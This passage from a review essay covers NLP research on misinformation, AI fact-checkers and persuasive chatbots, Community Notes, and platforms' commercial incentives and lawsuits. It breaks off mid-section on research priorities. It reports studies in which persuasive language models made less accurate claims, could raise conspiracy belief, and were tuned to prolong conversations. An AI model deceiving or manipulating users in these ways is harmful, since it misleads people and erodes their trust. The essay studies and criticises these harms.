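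This large improvement weakens the objection that machines cannot refute a claim before a human has done so. Earlier fact-checks may still help, however. Lu and Setiawan cite research showing that search engines' date filters let later pages through, and *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) shows that some new claims concern old facts that a model has already learned. Rothermel and colleagues still considered the results inadequate, because their main measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. They compared the best result to about one completely reversed verdict among 22 otherwise perfect ones.

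Recent models also make different mistakes. In *LiveFact* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly identified 83 per cent of 1,390 fake claims and called only three real. It called most of the others ambiguous or gave no answer. This is safer than calling a fake claim real, but it doesn't tell the reader that the claim is fake.

Finer judgements are harder for language models. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to reproduce PolitiFact's verdicts on a six-point scale from "true" to "pants on fire". Standard models without extra information scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and weights all six verdicts equally. Web search helped moderately. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90, but each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict,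 so the model mainly had to find the right summary and copy its verdict. This would be useful when a politician repeats a claim that journalists have already checked, but journalists would still have to check new claims.

### Whether a verdict helps the reader

An accurate fact-check can still leave people no better at telling true from false. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw fact-checks by people.

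The researchers measured discernment, the percentage of true headlines that someone believes minus the percentage of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance. ChatGPT correctly labelled 90 per cent of the false headlines, but only 15 per cent of the true ones. It called 20 per cent of the true headlines false and was unsure about the rest. Participants became 13 points less likely to believe the true headlines it called false, and 9 points more likely to believe the false headlines it was unsure about.

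*Beyond AI advice* (2026) puts ChatGPT's overall accuracy at about 52 per cent, counting "unsure" as wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a bad fact-checker doesn't help, but weaker evidence about the effects of a good one. It also shows why researchers should report results for true claims separately. The human fact-checks worked mainly by making people more willing to believe true headlines, which a tool designed only to catch falsehoods would not do.

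He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, repeated the test with a much better system. They gave 705 Americans chatbots based on GPT-5.1 with web search, some configured to lean left and others right. The chatbots labelled 80 to 91 per cent of headlines correctly. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after at least one exchange with a chatbot.

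| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People mostly followed a chatbot's verdict, right or wrong, even when its politics differed from their own, so its accuracy matters a great deal. But this test was easy for the chatbots, because the false headlines came from fact-checking sites and the chatbots had instructions to consult such sites where possible.

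The benefit may not last once people stop using the tool. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore on real photographs with false captions. One group discussed the captions with a chatbot that led them through the checks a professional would make. Their discernment immediately improved by about 0.1 standard deviations, a very small effect, and they became less willing to share false claims. Simple links and written explanations also reduced sharing at first. A week later, without the chatbot, the chatbot group had no advantage over people who had received no help. They had evidently used the chatbot's answers without learning to check captions themselves.

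### Arguments that change minds

Longer conversations about a single belief have had much larger effects. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Many psychologists had assumed that evidence could not change such beliefs because they met psychological needs.

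Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then investigated why the method worked. In two experiments with 2,193 people, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The effect persisted when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, when they presented the exchange as a debate, when they halved the length of the replies, and when they replaced the conversation with a single message written for each participant. It shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments.

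Costello and colleagues concluded that people could probably do as well as the language model if they had the same evidence. That would explain why the conversations worked better than a label on a headline. A believer in a conspiracy theory usually has particular reasons for it, and a language model can answer them, whereas a general fact-check may address different ones. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and a committed believer at home might never start such a conversation.

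Facts can also mislead. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models. The models were instructed to persuade participants of a position on one of 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive, and worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point.

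The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One of these methods closely resembled Chai's technique for prolonging conversations, but its reward model predicted changes of opinion and chose from at least 12 replies at each turn. The method raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive system without access to the best models.

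A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original change. Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that conversations with AI also shifted support for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the human opponents included four world champion debaters. These results show what happens when people agree to talk to a persuasive model, but not how many would do so during an election, when rival campaigns might also be using such models.

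Conversation can spread falsehoods as well as correct them. He and colleagues cite a preliminary 2026 study in which language models were "as effective at increasing conspiracy belief as decreasing it". Research on how to correct people can therefore also be used to mislead them, an example of the dual use that Hovy and Spruit described in 2016.

### Notes that the crowd must approve

Community Notes, a feature of X, brings corrections to people who have not asked for them. Volunteers write short notes with sources about misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The algorithm estimates each rating roughly as follows:

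rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Suppose 90 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 10 right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. All the raters are equally generous, and the overall average is 0.5. The ratings below are invented.

| Note | Average from left | Average from right | Simple average | Slant | Helpfulness |
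|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mocks a conservative politician | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Links to official figures | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The mocking note would win an ordinary vote, but the algorithm attributes the note's popularity to its slant and gives it a helpfulness score of zero. The real system also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings.

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI systems that write notes on posts. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one for three months and submitted 1,614 notes. Raters of all political leanings rated its notes higher than human ones, although the advantage was smallest on the right. But 13 per cent of the AI notes reached the threshold for display, compared with 18 per cent of human notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker attributed the gap partly to timing. X released posts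 to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the human notes usually came first and collected more ratings.

X's own system has since reached a far larger scale. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that the system wrote 52 per cent of the notes that X displayed in June 2026. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42 per cent had only AI-written notes. These are X's own figures, but X publishes the ratings and the scoring algorithm, so outsiders can check much of what the paper reports.

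Notes seem to slow the spread of misleading posts. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. A late note cannot undo earlier sharing, which is a good reason to let machines write the first draft. But a helpful rating shows only that people with different politics liked a note, not that the note was accurate or corrected anyone's belief. Neither Li and Bakker nor Miller and colleagues tested this.

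### How much misinformation people see

The value of this work depends on how much damage misinformation does. Church and colleagues relied partly on the illusory truth effect, by which repetition makes a claim more convincing. Psychologists have studied it since 1977, when Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found that students rated plausible statements as truer when they heard them again weeks later. In 2018, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand found the same effect for fake news headlines after a single earlier exposure, even when a label marked them as disputed. Repetition did not make absurd claims, such as that the Earth is a perfect square, more believable.

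This effect gives researchers a reason to work on speed and on recognising new wordings of claims that fact-checkers have already refuted. It does not show how often people encounter false claims.

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, *Science*, 2018), the best-known study on that subject, tracked about 126,000 stories that spread on Twitter from 2006 to 2017 and that six fact-checking organisations had rated. People were 70 per cent more likely to retweet a false story than a true one, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both kinds at similar rates, so human choices explained the difference. If that is right, removing bots would help less than changing what people share or what a feed promotes.

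But fact-checkers had thought most of these stories worth investigating, and such stories may spread differently from ordinary news. False stories can also spread faster than true ones and still make up a tiny part of what people read. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argued in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that average exposure to false and inflammatory content is low, and found that exposure is concentrated in a small group who often seek it out. Grinberg and colleagues reported that 1 per cent of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to fake news sources during the 2016 US election. Allen and colleagues estimated in 2020 that fake news made up 0.15 per cent of Americans' daily media diet, including television.

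Misinformation can do harm even when average exposure is low. One believer in the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory took a gun to a restaurant, and a few thousand unvaccinated families in one area can start an outbreak. Budak and colleagues accepted that the people with the most exposure matter, and wanted platforms to be accountable for that exposure. They also noted that most of the evidence comes from the United States and western Europe, so it may not apply well to countries where platforms spend less on moderation.

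The estimates also depend on what counts as misinformation. In 2024, Allen, Watts and Rand studied links about vaccines on Facebook in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false received 8.7 million views, or 0.3 per cent of the total. One *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died after vaccination reached nearly 55 million people. The story was accurate, but its headline could suggest the vaccine had killed him. The researchers estimated that unflagged links sceptical of vaccines reduced people's intention to get vaccinated 46 times as much as the flagged ones, because so many more people saw them.

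This finding matters more for research priorities than the average does. A classifier that separates true from false would not flag the *Chicago Tribune* story, and neither would most detectors in the literature. VeriTaS does include a separate judgement of whether a claim misleads by omitting context, and AVeriTeC has a category for cherry-picking. If Budak and colleagues are right, researchers should also put less effort into protecting the average reader in rich countries and more into languages with little moderation and the few people who see falsehoods every day. The people who see falsehoods every day are also the least likely to consult a fact-checking chatbot.

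### A large literature with few users

NLP researchers studied misinformation for years, but their work seldom reached users. They improved verdicts on claims that others had already checked, often without deciding who needed the verdicts. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, lists several verification tools but reports limited adoption in newsrooms. Karamolegkou and colleagues called for evaluation based on real tasks and closer work with fact-checkers and moderators, which suggests that neither was yet routine.

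Community Notes is the clearest exception, and it partly contradicts Church and colleagues' claim that technical work cannot help while platforms profit from engagement. X adopted AI note-writing at scale, although other companies may have commercial reasons not to use researchers' tools. Community Notes also shows that accuracy is no longer the only obstacle. Among notes on X still without a clear verdict from raters, 54 per cent had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for display. A better detector would not help those notes, because they need more ratings.

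## Commercial incentives: what companies deploy and what researchers study

A toxicity filter or a calmer feed protects people only if a company installs it. Church and colleagues' fourth premise was that companies paid by engagement have no reason to install such tools, so better classifiers will not reduce the harm. Whether that is right depends on how much a company would lose by behaving better and how much it would lose if someone proved it had behaved badly, an amount that US courts raised sharply in 2026. Companies also fund and employ many NLP researchers and supply them with data, so profit could affect which harms the field studies as well as which remedies reach the public.

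### The reversed classifier

Church and colleagues imagine a company that uses a perfect toxicity classifier to promote the posts it flags, because toxic posts raise engagement and advertisers pay for engagement.

The company's choice depends on a simple profit function:

profit = revenue from engagement − (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)

Church and colleagues thought that penalties could work. They noted that there is less toxicity in China, where penalties can be severe and nobody is sure where the limits are. They also pointed out that lawsuits had led California's electricity companies to prevent forest fires.

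The table applies the formula to an ordinary classifier, which sometimes hides harmless posts too. The figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| Use of the classifier | Revenue | Chance of a penalty | Profit if the penalty is 50 | Profit if it is 200 | Profit if it is 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide toxic posts | 90 | 1% | 89.5 | 88 | 85 |
| Leave it switched off | 100 | 5% | 97.5 | 90 | 75 |
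| Promote toxic posts | 120 | 20% | 110 | 80 | 20 |

If the penalty is 50, the company does best by promoting toxic posts. If it is 200, the company does best by switching the classifier off. Hiding toxic posts becomes the best option only when the penalty exceeds 250. A moderate fine can therefore stop the company from promoting toxic posts without getting it to hide them.

Research can alter this result. If outside auditors made bad conduct easier to prove and so doubled every chance in the table, hiding would be the best choice at a penalty of 200, with a profit of 86 against 80 and 40 for the other two options. A better classifier could also help. A perfect one would hide no harmless posts, so the revenue from hiding might rise to 97. It would also be better at finding posts to promote, so the revenue from promotion might rise to 125. Hiding would then be the most profitable choice once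 the penalty passed about 147, instead of 250. At a penalty of 50, however, promotion would be even more profitable than before. The thought experiment is right where penalties are negligible, but where they are substantial, a better classifier reduces the penalty needed to change a company's behaviour.

The example also assumes that toxic posts are profitable. In the experiments that reranked people's feeds, moving hostile posts up or down had no significant effect on engagement, and time spent changed only slightly in the six-month trial. If toxic posts add so little revenue, a modest penalty would outweigh it.

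### Companies that gave up engagement

Some companies have chosen less engagement without a court order. In 2015, Reddit closed two communities, one that mocked fat people and one that was openly racist. Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied the effects in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), using more than 100 million posts and comments. The paper is apparently the source of Fisher's figure of 80 per cent for the fall in hate speech. More accounts than expected stopped using the site, so Reddit lost some activity. The loss did not ruin Reddit, which sold shares to the public in 2024.

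In 2018 Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced a more ambitious plan to redesign the company's systems to promote "healthy" conversations instead of engaging ones. The plan failed, and Fisher, whom Church and colleagues quoted, gave three possible reasons: Dorsey's attention drifted, investors pressed for growth, and managers disliked the remedies. Employees' accounts suggested that all three played a part. Of these, only the demand for growth came from shareholders, and shareholder pressure varies from company to company. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so its investors could not force him to pursue engagement or to stop pursuing it.

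A company gives up a sideline more easily than its main business. Church worked at AT&T when it tried to stop pornographers and fraudsters from using its 976 telephone numbers. The rules obliged AT&T to carry the calls, so it introduced 900 numbers under contracts that allowed it to refuse a business. It had a respectable brand to protect and little to lose, but there were too many dubious businesses for it to keep up with. AT&T was willing to act but lacked a cheap way to detect abuse, which is a point in favour of classifiers.

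Advertisers can also punish a platform, with mixed results. In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook in protest at hate speech. Facebook's revenue for that quarter was still 22 per cent higher than a year earlier, because most of its millions of advertisers were small businesses that had not joined the boycott. X was more vulnerable because it depended more on large brands, which could easily spend their money elsewhere. Elon Musk, who bought it in October 2022, said the following July that its advertising revenue had fallen by about half.

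Church and colleagues were optimistic about the long run. They compared social media to the Wild West, where lawlessness ended because it was bad for business, and took the 2022 layoffs at Twitter and Facebook as a sign that misinformation might become less profitable. But Meta's annual profit rose from $23 billion in 2022 to $62 billion in 2024. Disorder may be bad for business in general but still good for one company, in which case somebody else has to make it unprofitable for that company.

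### Juries, settlements and rival apps

Social media companies face thousands of US lawsuits from individuals, school districts and governments over products allegedly designed to addict children. In March 2026, the jury in the first case to go to trial in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) said the industry's "free rein to addict and harm children is over". Meta alone made about $7 million an hour in 2024, so the award mattered mainly as a guide to other cases, since two thousand awards of that size would total $12 billion.

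The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social*, 2026).

A second Los Angeles trial was due to test claims by two teenagers, aged 16 and 18, against YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat. The teenagers said they had started using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at about 9, and blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive habits. TikTok and YouTube settled early, and Meta settled with one plaintiff just before the trial and with the other after jury selection began. Snap settled with both on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026). The companies deny that they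 designed their platforms to addict young people. Settlements raise the cost of these designs but do not establish which feature, if any, made a plaintiff ill, so they cannot replace the missing experiments on ranking and overuse.

The largest settlement came during a separate trial in Oakland. The states alleged that Meta had set out to "entice, engage and ultimately ensnare" young users and had misled the public about the risks, according to CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026). Less than ten days into the trial, Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys general of US states and territories $12 billion, plus about $5 billion more under certain conditions. Another deal, with Texas, brought the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Meta denied the allegations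 and admitted no wrongdoing.

The agreement also changes the product. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes limits on teenagers' access at night, like counts hidden by default, prompts to take a break, and an option to switch to a chronological feed. The settlement does not address infinite scroll, as the Stanford researcher Jennifer King pointed out. The feed remains personalised unless a teenager chooses the chronological option.

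Meta owes the additional $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and payments. This clause addresses what Church and colleagues called a "race to the bottom" among competitors. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) similarly argues that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another. Suppose a night-time block costs Meta $3 billion if teenagers switch to TikTok, but $1 billion if TikTok has the same block. Binding TikTok would then be worth $2 billion to Meta. If the rivals agree, Meta must also extend its night-time block and tighten the daily limit, so teenagers could benefit too.

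The same clause gives the states a financial reason to impose Meta's preferred rules on its competitors, even if other rules would protect children better. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, called the payment a "bounty" and found no precedent for it. TikTok then reached a similar deal with Alabama. It will pay $116.2 million up front and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle.

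### Penalties for deception, and profits from fraud

*'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty on Meta in October 2026, with 15 per cent annual interest. This is more than the guaranteed part of the national settlement. A jury had found that Meta misled Facebook users 43,899,720 times about matters including privacy, misinformation and hate speech. The maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation would have come to about $219 billion, but the judge set it at roughly $570. Meta has said it will appeal.

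That case punished Meta for deceiving its users about how it handled harmful posts, but it did not make the posts themselves unlawful. A company could avoid such penalties by moderating better or, more cheaply, by promising less. Still, the case gives researchers' measurements a use in court. If a company says its system removes nearly all hate speech, an independent sample of what users see can help show whether that is true.

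European law addresses design more directly. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine a large platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. TikTok called the finding false and without merit. The maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, but it may still be too low to deter the company from using a feature that earns more than the fine.

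The best evidence that a company compares profits with penalties concerns fraud. Reuters reported in November 2025 on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to one document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with a higher legal risk, almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement over them would cost. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion.

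Meta also had a classifier that estimated how likely an advertiser was to be committing fraud. Reuters reported that the company banned advertisers only if the estimated likelihood was at least 95 per cent, and charged higher prices to suspects below that threshold. Higher prices also discourage advertisers, which Meta said was their purpose, so this is not quite the reversed classifier. But Meta did earn money from advertisers it correctly suspected of fraud. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10 per cent estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements. He added that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in 18 months.

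Premise 4 fits this case well. Meta already had a detector, and a more accurate one would have helped only if managers had lowered the threshold or if it had let them ban more fraudsters at the same threshold. A $1 billion penalty gave them little reason to do more when revenue was $7 billion a year. The sums in the 2026 cases are large enough to change such a calculation, but the biggest penalty can still be appealed and was for different conduct.

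### Chatbots: lawsuits, laws and advertising

Companies have also settled lawsuits over companion chatbots before a verdict. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families, including that of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot. By then, Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI faces a lawsuit from the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI has denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke the company's terms of use.

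A California law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if users might otherwise be misled, maintain a procedure for responding to suicidal users, and remind users they know are children, at least every three hours, to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier draft would also have required operators to prevent unpredictable rewards, the mechanism in the slot-machine comparison, but legislators removed that clause. The final law therefore regulates chatbots' messages to users more than the goals developers train them to pursue.

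Advertising could make long conversations more valuable to the companies that run chatbots. Suppose each message costs one cent to answer. A subscriber on a flat fee who sends 300 extra messages in a month costs the company $3. If advertisements earn two cents per message, a free user who sends as many extra messages brings in $6, a profit of $3. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a change of business model can make long conversations profitable instead of loss-making, even if the technology stays the same.

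In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to select advertisements elsewhere on its platforms. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for people on the free plan and a cheap subscription. It said that advertisements would not influence answers and that it did not optimise for time spent. Anthropic announced the same month that its chatbot, Claude, would not carry advertisements, arguing that they would create an incentive to raise engagement. Anthropic earns much of its money from businesses, so it gave up less revenue than a company with hundreds of millions of free users would have.

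A researcher could test these promises by opening free accounts that carry advertisements and paid accounts that don't, holding the same scripted conversations on both, and comparing how the chatbot responds to a goodbye. Any difference might not be due to advertising, because free and paid users often get different models. Repeating the test after each update would show whether the chatbot had become harder to leave as advertising grew.

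### Industry's place in NLP research

The same companies play a large part in NLP research. Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues measured industry's presence in *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), using records of 78,187 NLP publications and the CVs of 701 authors. The presence of industry among authors was steady for years, then nearly tripled between 2017 and 2022 (up 180 per cent). A few companies accounted for most of the publications, and companies also funded academic researchers through grants and internships.

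Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2024), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, estimated how much each sponsor contributed to the main ACL conferences from 2014 to 2023. They used published sponsorship tiers, giving the top tier a weight of 1 and halving the weight for each tier below. Meta had the largest share of the weighted total at 8.1 per cent, followed by Google with 7.7, Amazon with 7.2 and Baidu with 6.8. These are not shares of the money given. The two researchers asked the ACL's treasurer for the actual amounts but received no answer.

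Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis also estimated which organisations' papers received the most citations. Google and Meta came first and second, ahead of Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and 19 organisations received about a third of all citations. But they took affiliations from authors' current Google Scholar profiles, so if someone wrote an influential paper at a university and later joined Google, they counted its citations as Google's. That error could easily inflate the companies' share, because so many researchers have moved from universities to companies. They acknowledged that affiliations might have changed, but thought the overall pattern was clear enough anyway.

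Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis mainly objected to how NLP researchers judge a contribution. Most papers compare systems on benchmarks and report the scores in tables. They counted the experimental results in the tables of the 50 most-cited papers from each year and found that the number had risen markedly. Most recent papers had between 100 and 300. They argued that a field which rewards the highest score favours whoever can afford the largest model. By their comparison, training one large model costs about as much as the annual research budget of a university near the top 15 per cent in the United States, and 100 times the median budget.

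Large models are also the ones companies can sell, so on this view researchers are developing products while believing that they are following a neutral scientific standard. This could explain some neglect of addictive design. Researchers can use a benchmark to test whether a system classifies more posts correctly, but finding out whether people spent their evenings as they had hoped to takes months of fieldwork and has no leaderboard. But benchmark culture could equally have encouraged work on misinformation and bias, since both have plenty of data sets, so it explains how researchers study harms better than which harms they choose.

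Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis described their paper as an opinion piece, and some of its claims go well beyond the evidence. They dismissed most work on AI ethics as somewhere between "malicious manipulation" and "harmful diversions", which hardly fits the face recognition audit. They also hoped to analyse topics to find out whether research had become narrower, but did not complete the analysis. Their figures show that companies are prominent in the field, but not that companies changed what it studies.

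### Funding, data and jobs

Companies could influence the choice of research topics by funding research, controlling data, or employing researchers and the students academics train. The evidence for these three kinds of influence differs considerably.

The evidence that company funding influences what NLP researchers study is mostly indirect. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos found in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020) that private-sector researchers specialised in deep learning at the expense of other subjects, including the social and ethical implications of AI. That may reflect whom companies hire, and it does not show that a grant would change what a professor studies. The evidence is better in medicine, where Fabbri and colleagues reviewed 36 studies in 2018 and concluded that industry sponsorship tends to steer health research towards products that companies can sell. The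 same could plausibly happen in NLP, but a convincing test would have to follow researchers before and after they received company money and compare them with similar researchers who received none.

The effect of data access on what researchers study is much better documented. In 2023, X ended researchers' long-standing free access to posts. That November, Reuters reported on a survey of 167 researchers by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for such access. They described 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to a different platform. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, but they reported specific changes to their research that followed a company's decision. Much of the affected work concerned misinformation and hate speech.

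Needing a company's permission can also affect a study's results. Meta gave academics unusual access for the experiments on the 2020 election, and Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, considered the research rigorous. But he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model, because Meta's employees ran the data analysis and knew better than the academics what could be studied. Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking during the election period to limit misinformation. The normal feed in the experiment reflected this change, which may have made the algorithm seem less harmful than usual.

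Companies' control over jobs can affect what individual papers say. In December 2020, Reuters reported that a senior manager at Google had told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommender systems, adding that this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges". The draft had expressed concern that such systems could promote disinformation and political polarisation. The published version said instead that they could promote accurate information and diversity of content, and it did not credit Google's researchers. The paper concerned a harm that critics accuse the field of neglecting, but it is a single case.

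Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, the co-author of the face recognition audit, became public the same month. She had refused to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models unless Google explained why. Google said the paper did not meet its standards and it had accepted her resignation, while she said the company had fired her. The paper was published anyway and became one of the most cited in the field, but other employees may still have learned to avoid such disputes.

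The idea that job prospects influence what university researchers study is more speculative. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. A student who hopes to work at Meta has an obvious reason not to spend four years documenting Instagram's harms. But that student may choose speech recognition because it is interesting, and no study described here separates the two motives.

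Employment also gives researchers some power over companies. Church and colleagues thought that pressure from employees might work better than most other remedies. They cited Fisher's report that the share of Facebook's staff who were proud to work there fell from 87 to 70 per cent in a year. A company that needs scarce specialists has to care about this, though less so when other jobs are hard to find.

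### The case for working with companies

Defenders of industry research argue that companies have done much of the existing work on harm, and that nobody else could have done it. OpenAI helped run the month-long trial of ChatGPT and emotional dependence. Meta let academics change the feeds of real users, and X publishes the ratings and code behind Community Notes. Strauss and colleagues found that company papers on flattery are widely cited. Only the company knows how many hours each user spent on its chatbot and what happened after an update.

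Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis considered a version of this argument and rejected it. They said it assumes that scientific and commercial interests align, and makes research depend on the agreement of the companies that academics ought to scrutinise. This objection is stronger for studies that may do a company great harm, such as one finding that its product makes people ill, than for studies of how to make its chatbot more accurate.

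A case at Meta illustrates the risk. In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings by US school districts that described a 2020 study called Project Mercury. Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen to study the effects of giving up Facebook. According to the filings, people who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company stopped it because the method was flawed. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, so their expectations could have affected their answers. But publication would have let other researchers judge that flaw for themselves.

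Company research is therefore useful evidence about harm but a poor guide to how much harm there is, because outsiders don't know which unfavourable results are missing. Registering study plans and committing to publish whatever the results would reduce this problem. European law offers another remedy by giving approved researchers a right to request data from large platforms. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. X has challenged the fine in court.

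### Research that helps when incentives are bad

Outside audits are the clearest case. Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019) examined what happened after the face recognition audit named Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. All three released new versions within about a year, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not name, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group. With only five companies, other explanations are possible, but the contrast suggests that a company responds when a researcher publishes that company's error rates.

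Publicity alone will probably do less to curb addictive design, because giving it up costs a company more. The audit of farewells on companion apps could still matter if a court or regulator used it, since that would raise the chance of a penalty in the profit function. The audit suits this use because it names products, has a simple measure and needs no inside access. NLP researchers could do such audits on a large scale, since they already know how to simulate users and classify thousands of replies.

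Courts need different evidence from what benchmarks provide. A plaintiff has to show that a particular design caused harm and that the company could have acted differently. An experiment that removed one feature, such as autoplay or a reward for longer conversations, and measured the effect on unwanted use would address both. The company might reply that its product had changed since the experiment, so researchers would have to record the product version and test dates, and publish enough detail for an opposing expert to check the work.

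Regulators also need to know whether a remedy works. The independent auditor in the Meta settlement will have access to raw data and internal documents, and Meta must correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. However, the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, whom Bansal and Hendrix quoted. Outsiders could still recruit teenagers, with their parents' consent, and compare their actual and desired screen time before and after the changes. They would need to measure total screen time, because if a limit on Instagram merely sent teenagers to another app, measuring time on Instagram alone would make the settlement look like a success.

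Even ordinary classifier research becomes useful once a penalty creates demand for it. The settlement gives Meta a year to distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults, and sets accuracy thresholds. An error could lock an adult out at night or leave a child unprotected, and an age classifier may make more errors for some ethnic groups or dialects than for others. If it does, Meta would need methods from bias research to enforce limits on addictive design fairly.

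## Priority: how a research field could rank harms

An NLP researcher with a free year could make age checks fairer, audit a companion chatbot, collect misleading headlines or work on something unrelated to harm. Nobody coordinates these choices, so the field's priorities depend on researchers' interests, funding and chances of publication.

Jin and colleagues, who also labelled the ACL 2020 papers by topic, wanted researchers to have a better guide to choosing what to work on than intuition and word of mouth. They asked which technology a team should work on to do the most good, given its skills. Their answer draws on global priorities research, in which philosophers and economists study how to do the most good with limited resources.

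### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Jin and colleagues start from a test that many charities use to choose causes. A problem is important if solving it would do a lot of good, neglected if few people are working on it, and tractable if more work would bring progress. A problem has to do reasonably well on all three, because extra work on even an enormous problem achieves nothing if nobody can solve it, and little if thousands of capable people are already trying.

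To estimate importance, they add up a product's effects over all its uses:

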